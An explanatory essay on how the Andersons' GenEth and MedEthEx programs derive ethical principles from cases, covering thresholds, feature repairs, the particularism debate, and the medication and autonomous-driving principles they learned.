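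The resulting principle doesn't use the difference. One clause lets the car take control whenever the differential on keeping within the speed limit is at least 1 and the differential on preventing harm is at least −1. GenEth found these minimums by starting with the lowest values the ranges allow and raising them until the clause no longer supported the wrong action in any case. With a minimum of 0 for the speed limit, the clause would still let the car take control from the driver who moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. A minimum of 1 prevents this, so GenEth didn't need to raise it further.

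Suppose a driver is only slightly over the limit. Taking control scores +1 on keeping within the limit and leaving her alone scores −1, so the differential is 2. That meets the minimum of 1, and preventing harm is not at stake, so the car takes over from her too. No ethicist had given this verdict when GenEth derived the principle. A later test compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists, and included a question on mild speeding. Most of them agreed with the program on every question, so they presumably accepted this answer, although we could not have inferred this from the published training cases alone.

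Either verdict is defensible. *Need for speed?* defends a law that would, with few exceptions, require cars to have a device that prevents them from exceeding the speed limit, arguing that speeding is a major cause of avoidable deaths and serious injuries. This supports intervening, although drivers may object less to a device in every car than to a car that takes control from them. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, however, points out that people accept and sometimes expect a little speeding. For example, drivers may object when someone ahead of them keeps to the limit in the left-hand lane of a highway.

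If we decide that the car should leave the mildly speeding driver alone, the new case has differentials of 2 on autonomy and −2 on the speed limit. It does not contradict the case of the driver going much too fast, because the speed-limit differential there is 4. But the clause must now exclude taking control at a speed-limit differential of 2, so its minimum for that differential rises to 3, which the wider range makes possible.

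Moving the threshold can lead GenEth to drop a condition that is still needed. In the hospital case, taking control has a speed-limit differential of 2, so a minimum of 3 is enough to protect that driver, and GenEth can fit the training cases without the condition about harm. If it drops that condition, the clause will support taking control from someone who drives to hospital at a very high speed. The user should therefore enter that case as well before relying on the new threshold.

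The medication principle contradicts itself when a patient refuses a medicine and the benefit differential is exactly 3. After the user rescored Case 3, GenEth derived a clause that supports notifying whenever the benefit differential is at least 3. Another clause supports leaving the patient alone if doing so is no more than 3 worse on benefit and no more than 1 worse on harm or autonomy. Both clauses apply in this case, so the principle ranks each action above the other.

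This causes no trouble as long as one action's score is the negative of the other's, because every differential is then even. However, Anderson and Anderson planned to drop this symmetry in later work. If notifying scored +2 on benefit and not notifying scored −1, the user would have to decide which action is right.

### How many degrees are enough

In their 2009 plan, Anderson and Anderson made the number of degrees depend on "how many gradations are needed to distinguish between cases". That number can be very small. Suppose we hold the patient's refusal fixed and increase the benefit of the medicine. Since clauses contain only minimums, the verdict under a consistent principle can change only once, from leaving the patient alone to notifying. Two degrees of benefit, one on each side of the change, are enough to reproduce all these verdicts. We need a third only if the threshold moves,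 for example if it takes a larger benefit to override a firm refusal than a hesitant one.

By this standard, MedEthEx had more degrees than it needed. Under its principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if there is any harm or a severe loss of benefit. This advice is the same whether the harm is moderate or severe, and whether there is a small benefit or none. The program's 18 possible cases come from three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Two levels of each would have produced eight cases and the same advice.

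Recording extra degrees can still be useful, because a new case may later show that severe harm should receive a different verdict after all, and the user will then need to know which harms were severe. But people score less reliably when the steps are finer. Two nurses will usually agree on whether a medicine would help a lot or a little, but often disagree on whether it deserves a 6 or a 7 out of 10. On a very fine scale, two cases will also rarely have identical scores, so a search for identical cases with opposite verdicts will find little, and the user has to rely on the general test.

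Some degrees change over time. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. An overseer enters the greatest harm that missing a dose could do and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The overseer picks the level of harm from a short list, such as none, some or considerable, and enters similar information about the benefit. The robot calculates how the degrees rise or fall as the hours pass. This is a sensible way to get a fine scale, because the overseer has to make only rough judgements.

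It also means that a refusal can cross the threshold even if the patient does nothing new. In a scenario from the same work, a resident who is busy talking puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this. By the time of a second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder, and the robot tells a nurse.

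### Comparing degrees on different duties

After the repair, benefit runs from −2 to +2 and autonomy only from −1 to +1. These numbers rank amounts of benefit against each other, so the wider range does not mean that benefit can matter twice as much as autonomy. If we scored the second patient's benefit at +10 and −10, GenEth would still separate her case from Case 2, using a clause with a different minimum.

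They also assume that the steps within a duty are equal, since subtraction gives the same difference for +2 against 0 as for +1 against −1. Without the symmetry of the medication cases, this assumption would be a mistake if the step from a small benefit to a considerable one were much bigger than the step from no benefit to a small one.

Setting a threshold involves comparing the duties. When the user says that a considerable benefit justifies overriding a refusal and a small one does not, she has compared benefit with autonomy, even if she couldn't say exactly how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. Some philosophers doubt that we can make such comparisons without being arbitrary.

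### The charge that thresholds are arbitrary

The best-developed version of this dispute concerns deontology, the view that some acts are wrong in themselves even when they would have better consequences. A strict deontologist must forbid torturing one innocent person, even to save a million others from a hidden bomb. Many find this impossible to accept, and threshold deontology is a compromise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that a threshold deontologist might forbid torturing one person to save two but allow it if it would save a thousand. This raises the question of why the threshold is a thousand and not nine hundred or two thousand.

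The threshold can be fixed, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong. For example, it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. GenEth's clauses can express either kind of threshold. A single clause that requires a benefit differential of at least 3, however firm the refusal is, sets a fixed threshold. To make the threshold rise, we can add degrees of autonomy and write one clause for hesitant refusals and another, with a higher minimum, for firm ones.

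People can also manipulate thresholds. If we are one life short of the number that justifies killing an innocent person, it may seem that we could pull one more person into danger, kill the innocent person, and save everyone else. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander raised this puzzle as an objection to threshold deontology. A nurse who wants the robot to report a refusal can do something similar by describing a moderate benefit as considerable.

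According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Alexander's more basic complaint is that thresholds are foreign to deontology and that its defenders add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. This complaint has less force against the Andersons because they follow Ross, whose theory allowed duties to be overridden from the beginning, so a threshold is not foreign to their theory. They still have to explain why the threshold belongs in one place rather than another.

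*Deontology and the Arbitrary* presses this demand with a series of 400 cases that differ only in the number of lives at stake. In the first, terrorists threaten to kill one hostage unless you murder somebody. In the second they threaten to kill two, and so on up to a plane carrying 400 people. A moderate deontologist says that the murder is wrong in the first case and permissible in the last. It must become permissible somewhere in between, but it is hard to see what could justify placing the change at any particular number. One reply is that a wise person weighs everything and judges well. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* dismisses this as bluff, because judgement needs considerations to work on and the reply supplies none.

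The most popular reply is that there is no exact number. A man does not stop being bald at a particular hair, yet some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not. Similarly, the murder might become gradually less wrong until it is permissible. But this only replaces an arbitrary number with an arbitrary range, since there is still no reason why the change should happen between 50 and 60 rather than between 7 and 20. Broad agreement about colours settles where the blurred boundary between red and orange lies, but agreement cannot settle a moral question this way, because a person has to be able to judge that everyone around her is wrong.

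This last step challenges the Andersons, who take their verdicts from cases on which ethicists agree. But if we trust verdicts on particular cases at all, they limit where the threshold can go. Someone who is sure of her verdicts about a slight improvement in comfort and about the end of debilitating symptoms has good reason to put the threshold between them. She may have no theory of why it belongs there, which would be a real defect, but she could not have put it just anywhere.

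Sometimes we can also explain it. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* contrasts its hostage cases with speeding to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Speed limits exist to reduce the risk to life and limb, and the excuse for breaking them is of the same kind, so we know what to consider even when we disagree about where to draw the line. This helps with the hospital driver in the 2014 cases, but less with the mildly speeding driver, where the car has to weigh safety against respect for her autonomy.

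Refusals of medicine fall somewhere in between. We respect them partly because patients usually know best what is good for them. This reason weakens as the benefit becomes larger and more obvious, so a threshold could lie between slight comfort and the end of debilitating symptoms. We also respect refusals because patients have a right to control what happens to their bodies, which does not weaken as the benefit grows. This second reason fits MedEthEx's verdict on the religious patient, whose fully autonomous refusal stands even if he will probably die.

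The range of reasonable thresholds will still contain borderline cases, such as a medicine that would help a patient moderately. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* proposes treating these as the law does. The aims of a law tell us roughly where a cutoff should fall, and legislators have to pick a point within that range. This is easier to accept for a care robot than for the hostage cases. If the robot's threshold is slightly too low, an overseer makes an unnecessary visit, and if it is slightly too high, a patient misses a moderate benefit. In the hostage cases, a small mistake about where the line falls means that somebody commits a murder they should not have committed, or wrongly lets a planeload of people die.

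## Choosing between a new feature and a difference of degree

GenEth's user separated Case 3 from Case 2 by widening the range for benefit, and Case 4 from Case 2 by adding interaction as a feature. The choice was easy for Case 3 because the patients in Cases 2 and 3 differ only in how much the medicine would help them. It is harder for Case 4, where the patient says nothing instead of refusing. We could describe this silence either as an absence of interaction or as a weaker objection than the refusal in Case 2.

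If both verdicts have passed the plausibility check, either repair works arithmetically, so the user has to choose on ethical grounds, by deciding what makes the cases different.

### Two ways to repair Case 4

Suppose the user widens the range for autonomy instead of adding interaction, so that an explicit refusal counts for 2 and silence for 1. In Case 2, leaving the patient alone scores +2 on autonomy and notifying scores −2, which gives a differential of 4. Case 4 stays at −2. Cases 1 and 3 also contain explicit refusals, so the user has to rescore them too.

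| Case | Preferred action | With interaction (harm, benefit, autonomy, interaction) | With graded autonomy (harm, benefit, autonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notify | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 2, 0, −4 |
| 2 | Do not notify | 0, −2, 2, 0 | 0, −2, 4 |
| 3 | Notify | 0, 4, −2, 0 | 0, 4, −4 |
| 4 | Notify | 0, 2, −2, 2 | 0, 2, −2 |

Cases 2 and 4 add up to (0, 0, 0, 2) with interaction and to (0, 0, 2) with graded autonomy. No other pair fails the test under either description, so both descriptions fit all four verdicts. But the reasons for notifying in Case 4 differ. With interaction, the patient's silence is itself a reason to send someone. With graded autonomy, silence only weakens the reason for leaving the patient alone, so a small benefit is enough to outweigh it.

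### Cases that separate the repairs

To choose between two repairs, we can look for a case where they lead to different verdicts, and judge it. Suppose the robot brings a vitamin tablet to a patient who can take it at any time, so missing this dose does her no harm. She doesn't respond. If we add interaction as a feature, notifying has the profile (0, 0, −2, 2), and the published principle supports it because an advantage of 1 on interaction is enough. If we grade autonomy instead, the profile is (0, 0, −2). Notifying then isn't better on any duty, so a verdict in favour of it would fail the plausibility check, and the only possible verdict is to leave her alone.

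(The robot might not reach that verdict unaided. To keep Cases 2 and 4 apart, the clause that covers Case 2 has to require at least 3 on autonomy, and leaving this patient alone is better by only 2. The user should enter the new case before relying on the principle.)

Most of us would want someone to check on her, just as we would if she hadn't answered the robot's good morning. If so, graded autonomy can't fully explain the difference between a refusal and silence.

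The opposite verdict, that the robot should leave her alone, would have counted less against interaction. We could have kept the feature and narrowed its clause to support notifying only when there is an advantage of at least 1 on both interaction and benefit. That clause would still cover Case 4 but not the vitamin tablet. The two repairs are unequal because a finer degree cannot supply a reason for an action that no existing duty favours. The most informative test of a proposed feature is therefore a case in which nothing else favours the action.

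We can test graded autonomy similarly, with a patient who responds but objects only weakly. The robot offers her a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and she says, "I'd rather not, I suppose." If a hesitant refusal counts for 1, as silence does, notifying has the same profile as in Case 4, so any principle that fits Case 4 must support notifying here too. If we use interaction instead, her case looks just like Case 2, because she has answered the robot. Opinions may differ, but she has still refused, and with so little at stake the robot should probably accept that.

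Both tests favour interaction over graded autonomy, but they don't show that interaction is the right feature. We may worry about a silent patient only because she could be ill. If so, the mistake was scoring harm at zero in Case 4. If notifying scores +1 on harm and not notifying scores −1, the profile becomes (2, 2, −2), which the existing clause about harm covers, so the user needs neither a new feature nor a wider range. This fits how Anderson and Anderson treat probability, as something that affects the degree of a feature.

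To separate possible harm from interaction, we need a silent patient who is obviously well. Suppose she is sitting up in bed reading a novel and ignoring the robot and its vitamin tablet.

| Patient | Interaction | Graded autonomy | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, and missing the dose costs nothing | Notify | Leave alone | Notify |
| Refuses hesitantly, and the benefit is small | Leave alone | Notify | Leave alone |
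| Silent but reading, and missing the dose costs nothing | Notify | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Most of us would leave the reader to her book. If we accept all three verdicts, adding possible harm as a feature is the only repair that fits them. In that case, the user in the published dialogue was right to see a difference in kind but may have named the wrong feature. Interaction could still matter for other reasons. We would want someone to visit a healthy patient who has spoken to nobody for a week, even though she is in no danger.

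Sometimes rival repairs agree on every case the robot will ever meet, so the choice between them affects only the robot's explanations. Anderson and Anderson want a robot to justify its action by citing the clause it used and the cases behind that clause. A description that leads to the right action for the wrong reason can still do harm, because people act on the explanations. A nurse who hears that a patient may be ill will hurry to the patient's room, but if she hears instead that the patient would benefit slightly from the medicine and hasn't refused it, she may bring it later.

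A user who already prefers one repair may judge the deciding case in a way that supports it, so it is better to ask a colleague who doesn't know which answer favours which repair.

### Recoding a degree as a yes-or-no feature

The user could also have repaired Case 3 by adding a feature, "the benefit is considerable", with a duty to maximise it. Benefit would keep its range of −1 to +1. On the new duty, notifying would score +1 in Case 3 and not notifying −1, and both would score 0 in Case 2. Case 3 would then have the profile (0, 2, −2, 2), the same numbers that Case 4 has with interaction. The numbers alone are therefore not enough to tell that one of these features is really a matter of degree.

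We can break up any scale in this way. If a benefit has degree *x* on a scale from 0 to *n*, then

*x* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ,

where *s*₁ is 1 if the benefit is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, *s*₂ is 1 if it is at least 2, and so on. The yes-or-no features therefore carry all the information in the original number.

Researchers who build programs for legal reasoning face the same choice. They call a yes-or-no feature a factor and a feature with a range of values a dimension. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases* gives the example of age. If the law only distinguishes adults from minors, every age above 18 is equivalent, and a factor is enough. In HYPO, an early program, only the two extreme points mattered for 10 of the 13 dimensions.

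Recoding degrees as separate features loses their ordering. On a scale, a benefit of 3 automatically meets any minimum that a benefit of 2 meets. With separate features, the user has to remember to score every enormous benefit as considerable too. Suppose a patient refuses a medicine that would restore her sight. The user adds the feature "the benefit is enormous" and scores it correctly, but forgets to score "the benefit is considerable". The principle that GenEth derived from the earlier cases doesn't use the new feature, so her benefit counts as small and the robot lets her refusal stand. On the original scale, scores of +3 and −3 would have given a differential of 6, which meets the minimum of 3 for notifying.

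Recoding the steps on a scale as separate features has a small advantage, because the steps can't then cancel each other out. This helps if one step matters much more than another. But if the steps are equal, recoding them can hide a contradiction.

Yes-or-no features also handle trade-offs badly. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss people who work abroad and want to change their country of tax residence. In one of their illustrations, nobody qualifies after less than 12 months away, and after 30 months people qualify even if they still earn up to 75% of their income at home. Between these points, the share of income they may earn at home rises with the length of absence, steeply until 18 months and then more slowly. We can't express this with one threshold for absence and one for income, because the absence required depends on the share of income earned at home. Bench-Capon and Atkinson conclude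 that some decisions of this kind need the actual magnitudes.

GenEth's clauses can approximate such a line in steps, with each clause requiring a little more absence and a little less foreign income than the one before. If cases are described by degree, the user only needs enough of them to produce the clauses, whereas with yes-or-no features she also has to name and score a feature for every step on both scales. Recoding a degree as a yes-or-no feature makes sense only if the same cut-off applies in every case.

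### What each repair costs

One drawback of a repair is that it can increase the number of possible profiles. Before the user dealt with Case 4, the symmetrical scores of the medication cases allowed three differentials for harm, five for benefit and three for autonomy, or 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 profiles. Adding interaction as a feature triples this to 135. Grading autonomy instead gives 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, and changing the harm score in Case 4 leaves the total at 45. GenEth has verdicts for only four of these profiles, so a larger total means more cases in which the robot relies on a principle that nobody has checked.

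A new feature also requires the user to enter one more score in every later case, and it may acquire a clause that overrides the other duties, as interaction did. Finer degrees leave the list of duties unchanged, but someone has to justify the scores. If a patient turns her face to the wall when the robot speaks, one nurse may count it as a refusal and score it 2, while another counts it as silence and scores it 1. Yes-or-no features have borderline cases too, such as a grunt that might or might not count as a response.

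These drawbacks matter most when we can't find a deciding case or can't agree on how to judge it. But the simpler description is not always safer. If the user wrongly adds interaction as a new feature, an overseer sometimes visits a patient who wanted to be left alone. A care home should prefer that mistake to wrongly treating autonomy as a matter of degree, which may lead the robot to ignore a patient who has lost consciousness.

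### The order in which cases arrive

GenEth prompts for a repair only when a new case causes a contradiction, so the description can depend on the order in which the user enters cases. Suppose a user thinks the robot should notify the overseer about the hesitant patient, and enters that case immediately after Case 3. It contradicts Case 2, so the user grades autonomy. When the user then enters Case 4 and scores silence at 1, nothing conflicts, and the program never prompts the user to consider interaction.

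Suppose the user enters Case 4 first. She adds interaction as a feature, and when the case of the hesitant patient contradicts Case 2, she also grades autonomy. Her five verdicts are the same as before, but the description now includes interaction. If she later decides that the robot should notify someone about the silent patient with the vitamin tablet, this description can accommodate that verdict, while the earlier description needs another repair.

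A third order removes the choice. If the vitamin tablet comes before Case 4, a verdict for notifying fails the plausibility check, and widening the range can't fix that. The user has to add a feature or correct a score, and either change will probably resolve Case 4 before she sees it.

One remedy is to record features when they seem relevant, without waiting for a contradiction. The ethicist in the driving example did this with the third case, in which a driver speeds to a hospital. The principle from the first two cases already gave the right verdict, but the ethicist still added two features, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm. Without them, the later case of the driver greatly exceeding the speed limit would have failed the plausibility check.

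The opposite remedy is to look for repairs that are no longer necessary. Anderson and Anderson let users remove redundant features. After each repair, we can remove one feature or narrow one range at a time and rerun the test for contradictions. In the published medication dialogue, every removal makes the test fail again, so the four cases need everything in the description. The user who added interaction and then graded autonomy could now delete interaction. She should first judge a case like the vitamin tablet, because a feature can be redundant for the cases entered so far and still matter for others.

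### Features that change direction

Some conflicts cannot be resolved by adding a feature or by distinguishing degrees of an existing one. GenEth's clauses can express interactions between features, but each feature has only one duty, so GenEth cannot represent a feature that counts for an action in one situation and against it in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. Suppose two remarks differ only in how funny they are, and we prefer the funnier one at a party but the other at a funeral. With a duty to maximise humour, the differentials are 1 and −1, which sum to zero. The verdict about the funeral also fails the plausibility check by itself, so a wider range can't help.

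Adding a feature for the setting doesn't help either. Both remarks in the second case are for a funeral, so "this is a funeral" would score the same for each and subtraction would remove it. A profile records only how the two actions differ, but the circumstances that reverse a reason are often the same for both.

Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks that reasons in general behave this way, a view he calls holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that, on this view, a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may be a reason for the opposite side. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, I have a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but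 can count in its favour when the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Particularists see no grounds for expecting moral reasons to be more regular than other reasons, and they conclude that moral thought does not depend on principles.

Before we accept that a feature has changed direction, we should check that something else hasn't outweighed it. In Case 2, benefit seemed at first to count against notifying, and GenEth even suggested a duty to minimise it. We can test this by increasing the benefit while keeping everything else the same. In Case 3, a larger benefit made notifying the better action, so benefit had counted in favour of notifying all along. At the funeral, making the remark funnier makes it worse, so the direction has changed.

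### The generalist reply

Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, can accept examples like these. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a principle can specify when a feature counts. For example, a theory might hold that pleasure is good unless it is malicious. Similarly, Kant arguably held that happiness counts in favour of an action only if the action is compatible with the moral law.

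Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, makes the point more generally. For any feature, a rule could divide all possible cases by whether the feature counts for an action, against it, or not at all. Such a rule would have no exceptions and might even be simple. Schroeder finds this so obvious that he doubts the dispute was ever about it. He suggests that Dancy's real target is a view found in Ross, that nothing can be a reason unless some things are reasons in their own right, whatever the circumstances. GenEth's duties fit that view exactly, because a gain on a duty never counts against an action. Dancy's examples are therefore a problem for the Andersons' list of duties, even if they aren't a problem for principles in general.

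Dancy replies that if reasons vary in this way, any principle that happened to be true would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists answer that this depends on why the principle is true. If goodness simply is pleasure that isn't malicious, the exception for malicious pleasure is no accident. The dispute matters in practice to a GenEth user because a principle that fits her cases only by accident gives her no reason to expect it to fit the next one.

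Some particularists deny that any finite rule could combine reasons into a verdict. If they are right, GenEth's approach cannot work, because its principles are rules of this type. Selim Berker has argued that such particularists undermine their own position. They say that a reason "counts in favour" of an action, but it is hard to explain what this means if there is no general way in which reasons add up to a verdict.

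### Splitting a feature

A GenEth user can adopt the generalist reply by splitting humour into two features, humour among people enjoying themselves and humour among people mourning, with a duty to maximise the first and minimise the second. The party case then has the profile (1, 0) and the funeral case (0, 1), so the two judgements no longer contradict each other.

Dancy objects to a similar manoeuvre with promises. If a promise to do something immoral is no reason to do it, a generalist can say that the real reason is having promised to do something that isn't immoral. But people also make promises under threat, so the generalist adds that the promise wasn't made under duress, and may have to add many more conditions. Dancy argues that the result is no longer a reason and only guarantees that it contains one. The absence of threats is an enabling condition, without which the promise would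 not count, but it doesn't itself favour keeping the promise.

This seems right about explanations. If someone asks why you returned a book, you say you promised to and don't mention that nobody threatened you. But a split feature can give the correct verdict even if it combines a reason with its enabling conditions, and the user can note which part is the reason. A more elaborate program might represent the two separately from the start. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* develops a logic in which reasons hold by default and other considerations can defeat them, and applies it to Dancy's argument. Schroeder reports that Horty's model also represents enabling conditions and factors that make a reason stronger or weaker, using only general principles.

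Sometimes we can avoid splitting a feature by finding a more basic one. Suppose a patient keeps a vow of silence every Friday. Her silence is worrying on a Monday but not on a Friday, when a nurse who knew her might worry if she started chatting to the robot. Silence counts differently on the two days, but possible harm counts the same way, because on both days the nurse worries about whether something is wrong. Some generalists defend Ross this way, allowing derived reasons to vary from case to case as long as the basic reasons behind them always count the same way. Particularists reply that even the basic reasons vary, since the fact that it would be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow gives us no reason to do it.

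Holism also casts doubt on our vitamin tablet test, which removed every consideration except the patient's silence. Dancy compares such tests to measuring a footballer's contribution by how the team would have done with him alone on the field. He would say that what matters in the vitamin tablet case may not matter in Case 4. That is a good reason not to conclude from the test that interaction explains Case 4. But graded autonomy still fails the test, because the robot could actually face the patient with the vitamin tablet, and graded autonomy cannot produce the right verdict about her.

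If features can change direction so easily, excuses also become harder to dismiss. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, worry that holism combined with particularism allows an enormous range of considerations to be reasons for action. *Particularism Doesn't Flatten* (2014) defends a minimal version of particularism against a related objection they raise. The nurse who wanted the robot to report rude patients could say that rudeness matters in this case, even if it is irrelevant when a patient refuses a blanket. A particularist can still ask her what is special about this case, since Dancy accepts that there must be an explanation whenever a feature counts in one case but not in a similar one.

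Particularists and generalists agree that two cases with different verdicts must differ in some relevant way, but they may disagree about how much of the difference a judge has to state. A generalist might demand a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist might accept a reason. Some people would let the judge keep both verdicts even if she doesn't know what the difference is, as long as she accepts that there is one. That is sometimes the honest position, but GenEth's user can't record it. She has to name a difference and score it, change a verdict, or leave out one of the cases.

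Splitting can continue only as long as the user finds exceptions. McKeever and Ridge argue that we could not have the moral knowledge we do unless a finite number of considerations served as reasons, with a finite number of conditions that enable or defeat them. If they are right, the splitting eventually ends. Richard Holton thinks that no finite set of principles can explain every moral truth, in which case it may never end. Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* discusses a middle position, "weak particularism", on which some considerations change direction and others never do. A user who finds this plausible can keep a single duty to minimise harm and split humour or promise-keeping when a case requires it.

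## Deriving the principle again and testing it

A repair changes how some of the cases are scored, so GenEth also needs a new principle. It learns one from the full set of cases rather than adjusting the old principle. It does this by inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples.

Each case is a positive example, and the same case with its actions swapped is a negative one. A clause covers any example that meets all its minimums. GenEth searches for a principle that covers every positive example and no negative one.

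### How GenEth learns a principle

Anderson and Anderson described the procedure in 2014:

1. Begin with a single clause whose minimums are as low as the ranges allow, so that it covers every example, positive and negative.
2. Raise the minimums until the clause covers no negative example.
3. If some positive examples are now uncovered, add another clause with the lowest possible minimums. Raise these until the clause covers no negative example but still covers at least one of the remaining positive ones.
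4. Repeat the third step until every positive example is covered.

The first two driving cases involve three duties: to prevent collisions, to stay in lane and to respect the driver's autonomy. In Case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave him in control. The profile is (0, 0, 2), and reversing it gives (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with minimums of (−2, −2, −2), which both profiles meet. Raising the autonomy minimum to −1 excludes the reversed profile, so the program stops there.

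In Case 2, the driver drifts in and out of the lane and the car should take control. The case's profile is (0, 2, −2), and the reversed profile, (0, −2, 2), meets the clause that GenEth has just learned. The program therefore starts again from the lowest minimums. The new first clause requires at least −1 on both staying in lane and autonomy. It covers Case 1 but not Case 2, so GenEth adds a second clause, which requires at least 1 on staying in lane. A minimum of 0 would have been too low, because the reversed Case 1 scores 0 on that feature.

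GenEth raises each minimum only as far as it must, so the principle covers many cases that nobody has entered. This makes it more useful than a list of past verdicts, but its answers about new cases are guesses. Anderson and Anderson call these answers provisional.

Inductive logic programming suits ethics partly because it works with few examples, and ethicists agree on a limited number of cases. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) point out in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that people can also read the rules and correct them. Anderson and Anderson considered two other methods. Support vector machines can separate complicated sets of examples but provide almost no explanation for their answers. A decision tree built from the driving cases gave a rule that covered fewer new cases and was harder to read.

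### The final medication principle

After the user widened the range for benefit and added interaction, GenEth derived a principle with four clauses, which Anderson and Anderson printed in 2013. An action is preferable if it meets any one of them:

1. Its differential on harm is at least 1.
2. Its differential on interaction is at least 1.
3. Its differential on benefit is at least 3.
4. Its differentials are at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit, −1 on autonomy and −1 on interaction.

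The table checks these clauses against the four repaired cases. Each profile lists harm, benefit, autonomy and interaction, in that order. Interaction is zero in the first three cases because those patients answered the robot.

| Case | Profile | Covered by | Reversed profile | Excluded from clause 4 by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses, will come to harm | (2, 0, −2, 0) | Clause 1 | (−2, 0, 2, 0) | Harm |
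| 2. Refuses a small benefit | (0, −2, 2, 0) | Clause 4 | (0, 2, −2, 0) | Autonomy |
| 3. Refuses a considerable benefit | (0, 4, −2, 0) | Clause 3 | (0, −4, 2, 0) | Benefit |
| 4. Does not respond, small benefit | (0, 2, −2, 2) | Clause 2 | (0, −2, 2, −2) | Interaction |

The other three clauses exclude all four reversed profiles as well, so the principle fits the cases.

Each minimum in clause 4 excludes exactly one reversed case. If we deleted the minimum for benefit, for example, the principle would support leaving alone the patient who has debilitating symptoms. The minimum of 3 in clause 3 comes from Case 2, where notifying would have gained 2 on benefit and was still wrong. We can therefore trace every number in the principle to a verdict, so a user who doubts a number knows which verdict to reconsider.

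### Four verdicts and fourteen inferences

The earlier program, MedEthEx, is the Andersons' best-known example of learning from a few cases. Anderson and colleagues gave it the correct answers to four of its 18 possible profiles in 2006, and it derived a principle that also answered the other 14. An action is preferable if one of these conditions holds:

- It gains at least 3 on autonomy.
- It loses no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy.
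- It gains at least 1 on harm and loses no more than 2 on autonomy.
- It gains at least 3 on benefit and loses no more than 2 on autonomy.

Dyoub and colleagues mistakenly describe MedEthEx as adding up weighted duties and picking the action with the highest total. The 2006 work rejects linear weights and gives the clauses above.

The result is less impressive than the ratio of 14 to 4 suggests. One of the four verdicts was that a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die. In this scheme, doing better on a duty never counts against an action, so any principle that fits this verdict must also require the doctor to accept the eight less serious refusals that are fully autonomous. By the same reasoning, the other three verdicts determine the verdicts for four more profiles.

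That leaves only two profiles for which the four verdicts are compatible with either accepting the refusal or trying again. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and will lead to harm, moderate in one and severe in the other, but the patient loses no benefit. MedEthEx's answer, to try again, is sensible, but it came from the program's preference for clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would also have fitted the verdicts.

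Anderson and Anderson said in 2009 that the principle gives the correct answer in all 14 cases. This is not an independent check, because the correct answers came partly from the project's own ethicist. They also believed that nobody had explicitly stated the principle before. If so, the program was useful even where its answers followed from the training verdicts, because people often fail to notice what their verdicts have in common.

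### The driving principle

Anderson and Anderson derived a longer principle from all six driving cases. The car should prefer an action that meets any of these clauses:

1. It gains at least 1 on staying in lane.
2. It gains at least 1 on preventing collisions.
3. It gains at least 1 on preventing imminent harm to people.
4. It gains at least 1 on keeping within the speed limit and loses no more than 1 on preventing imminent harm.
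5. It loses no more than 1 on each of staying in lane, respect for autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

The principle fits all six cases, but Anderson and Anderson seem to have swapped two numbers when they matched clauses to cases. They say that clause 4 covers Case 1, in which the driver avoids an object, and clause 5 covers Case 5, in which the driver greatly exceeds the speed limit. Case 1 has a differential of 0 on the speed limit, so it cannot meet clause 4. Taking control in Case 5 loses 2 on autonomy, so Case 5 cannot meet clause 5. Clause 4 should be matched to Case 5, and clause 5 to Case 1. The swap changes no verdict, but a car that used the wrong numbers would cite the wrong case when it justified an action.

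A more serious problem is that the six cases do not need clause 2, the collision clause. Only the hay bale case meets it, and that case also meets clause 3, because taking control protects the driver. GenEth added the collision clause after the fourth case, when it could have added one about harm to people instead. The sixth case, with a person in the road, required a harm clause anyway, but the collision clause remained.

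This matters because clause 2 places no limit on harm to people. Suppose the car is about to scrape a parked van and can avoid it only by swerving into a cyclist. Clause 2 supports swerving, however badly the cyclist would be hurt, because swerving prevents damage to the vehicles. Clause 3 supports not swerving. No training case set damage to vehicles against harm to people, so none led GenEth to restrict clause 2.

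### Beyond the training cases

Fitting the training cases therefore doesn't guarantee sensible answers to new ones. Anderson and Anderson illustrated this in 2013 with a single duty and a single case, in which the preferred action satisfies the duty and the other violates it. The differential is 2, or −2 if the actions are swapped, so GenEth can exclude the swapped case by raising the minimum from −2 to −1. But two actions that do equally well have a differential of 0 in either order, which meets this minimum, so the rule ranks each above the other. Anderson and Anderson solved this by treating ties as negative examples too, which raises the minimum to 1.

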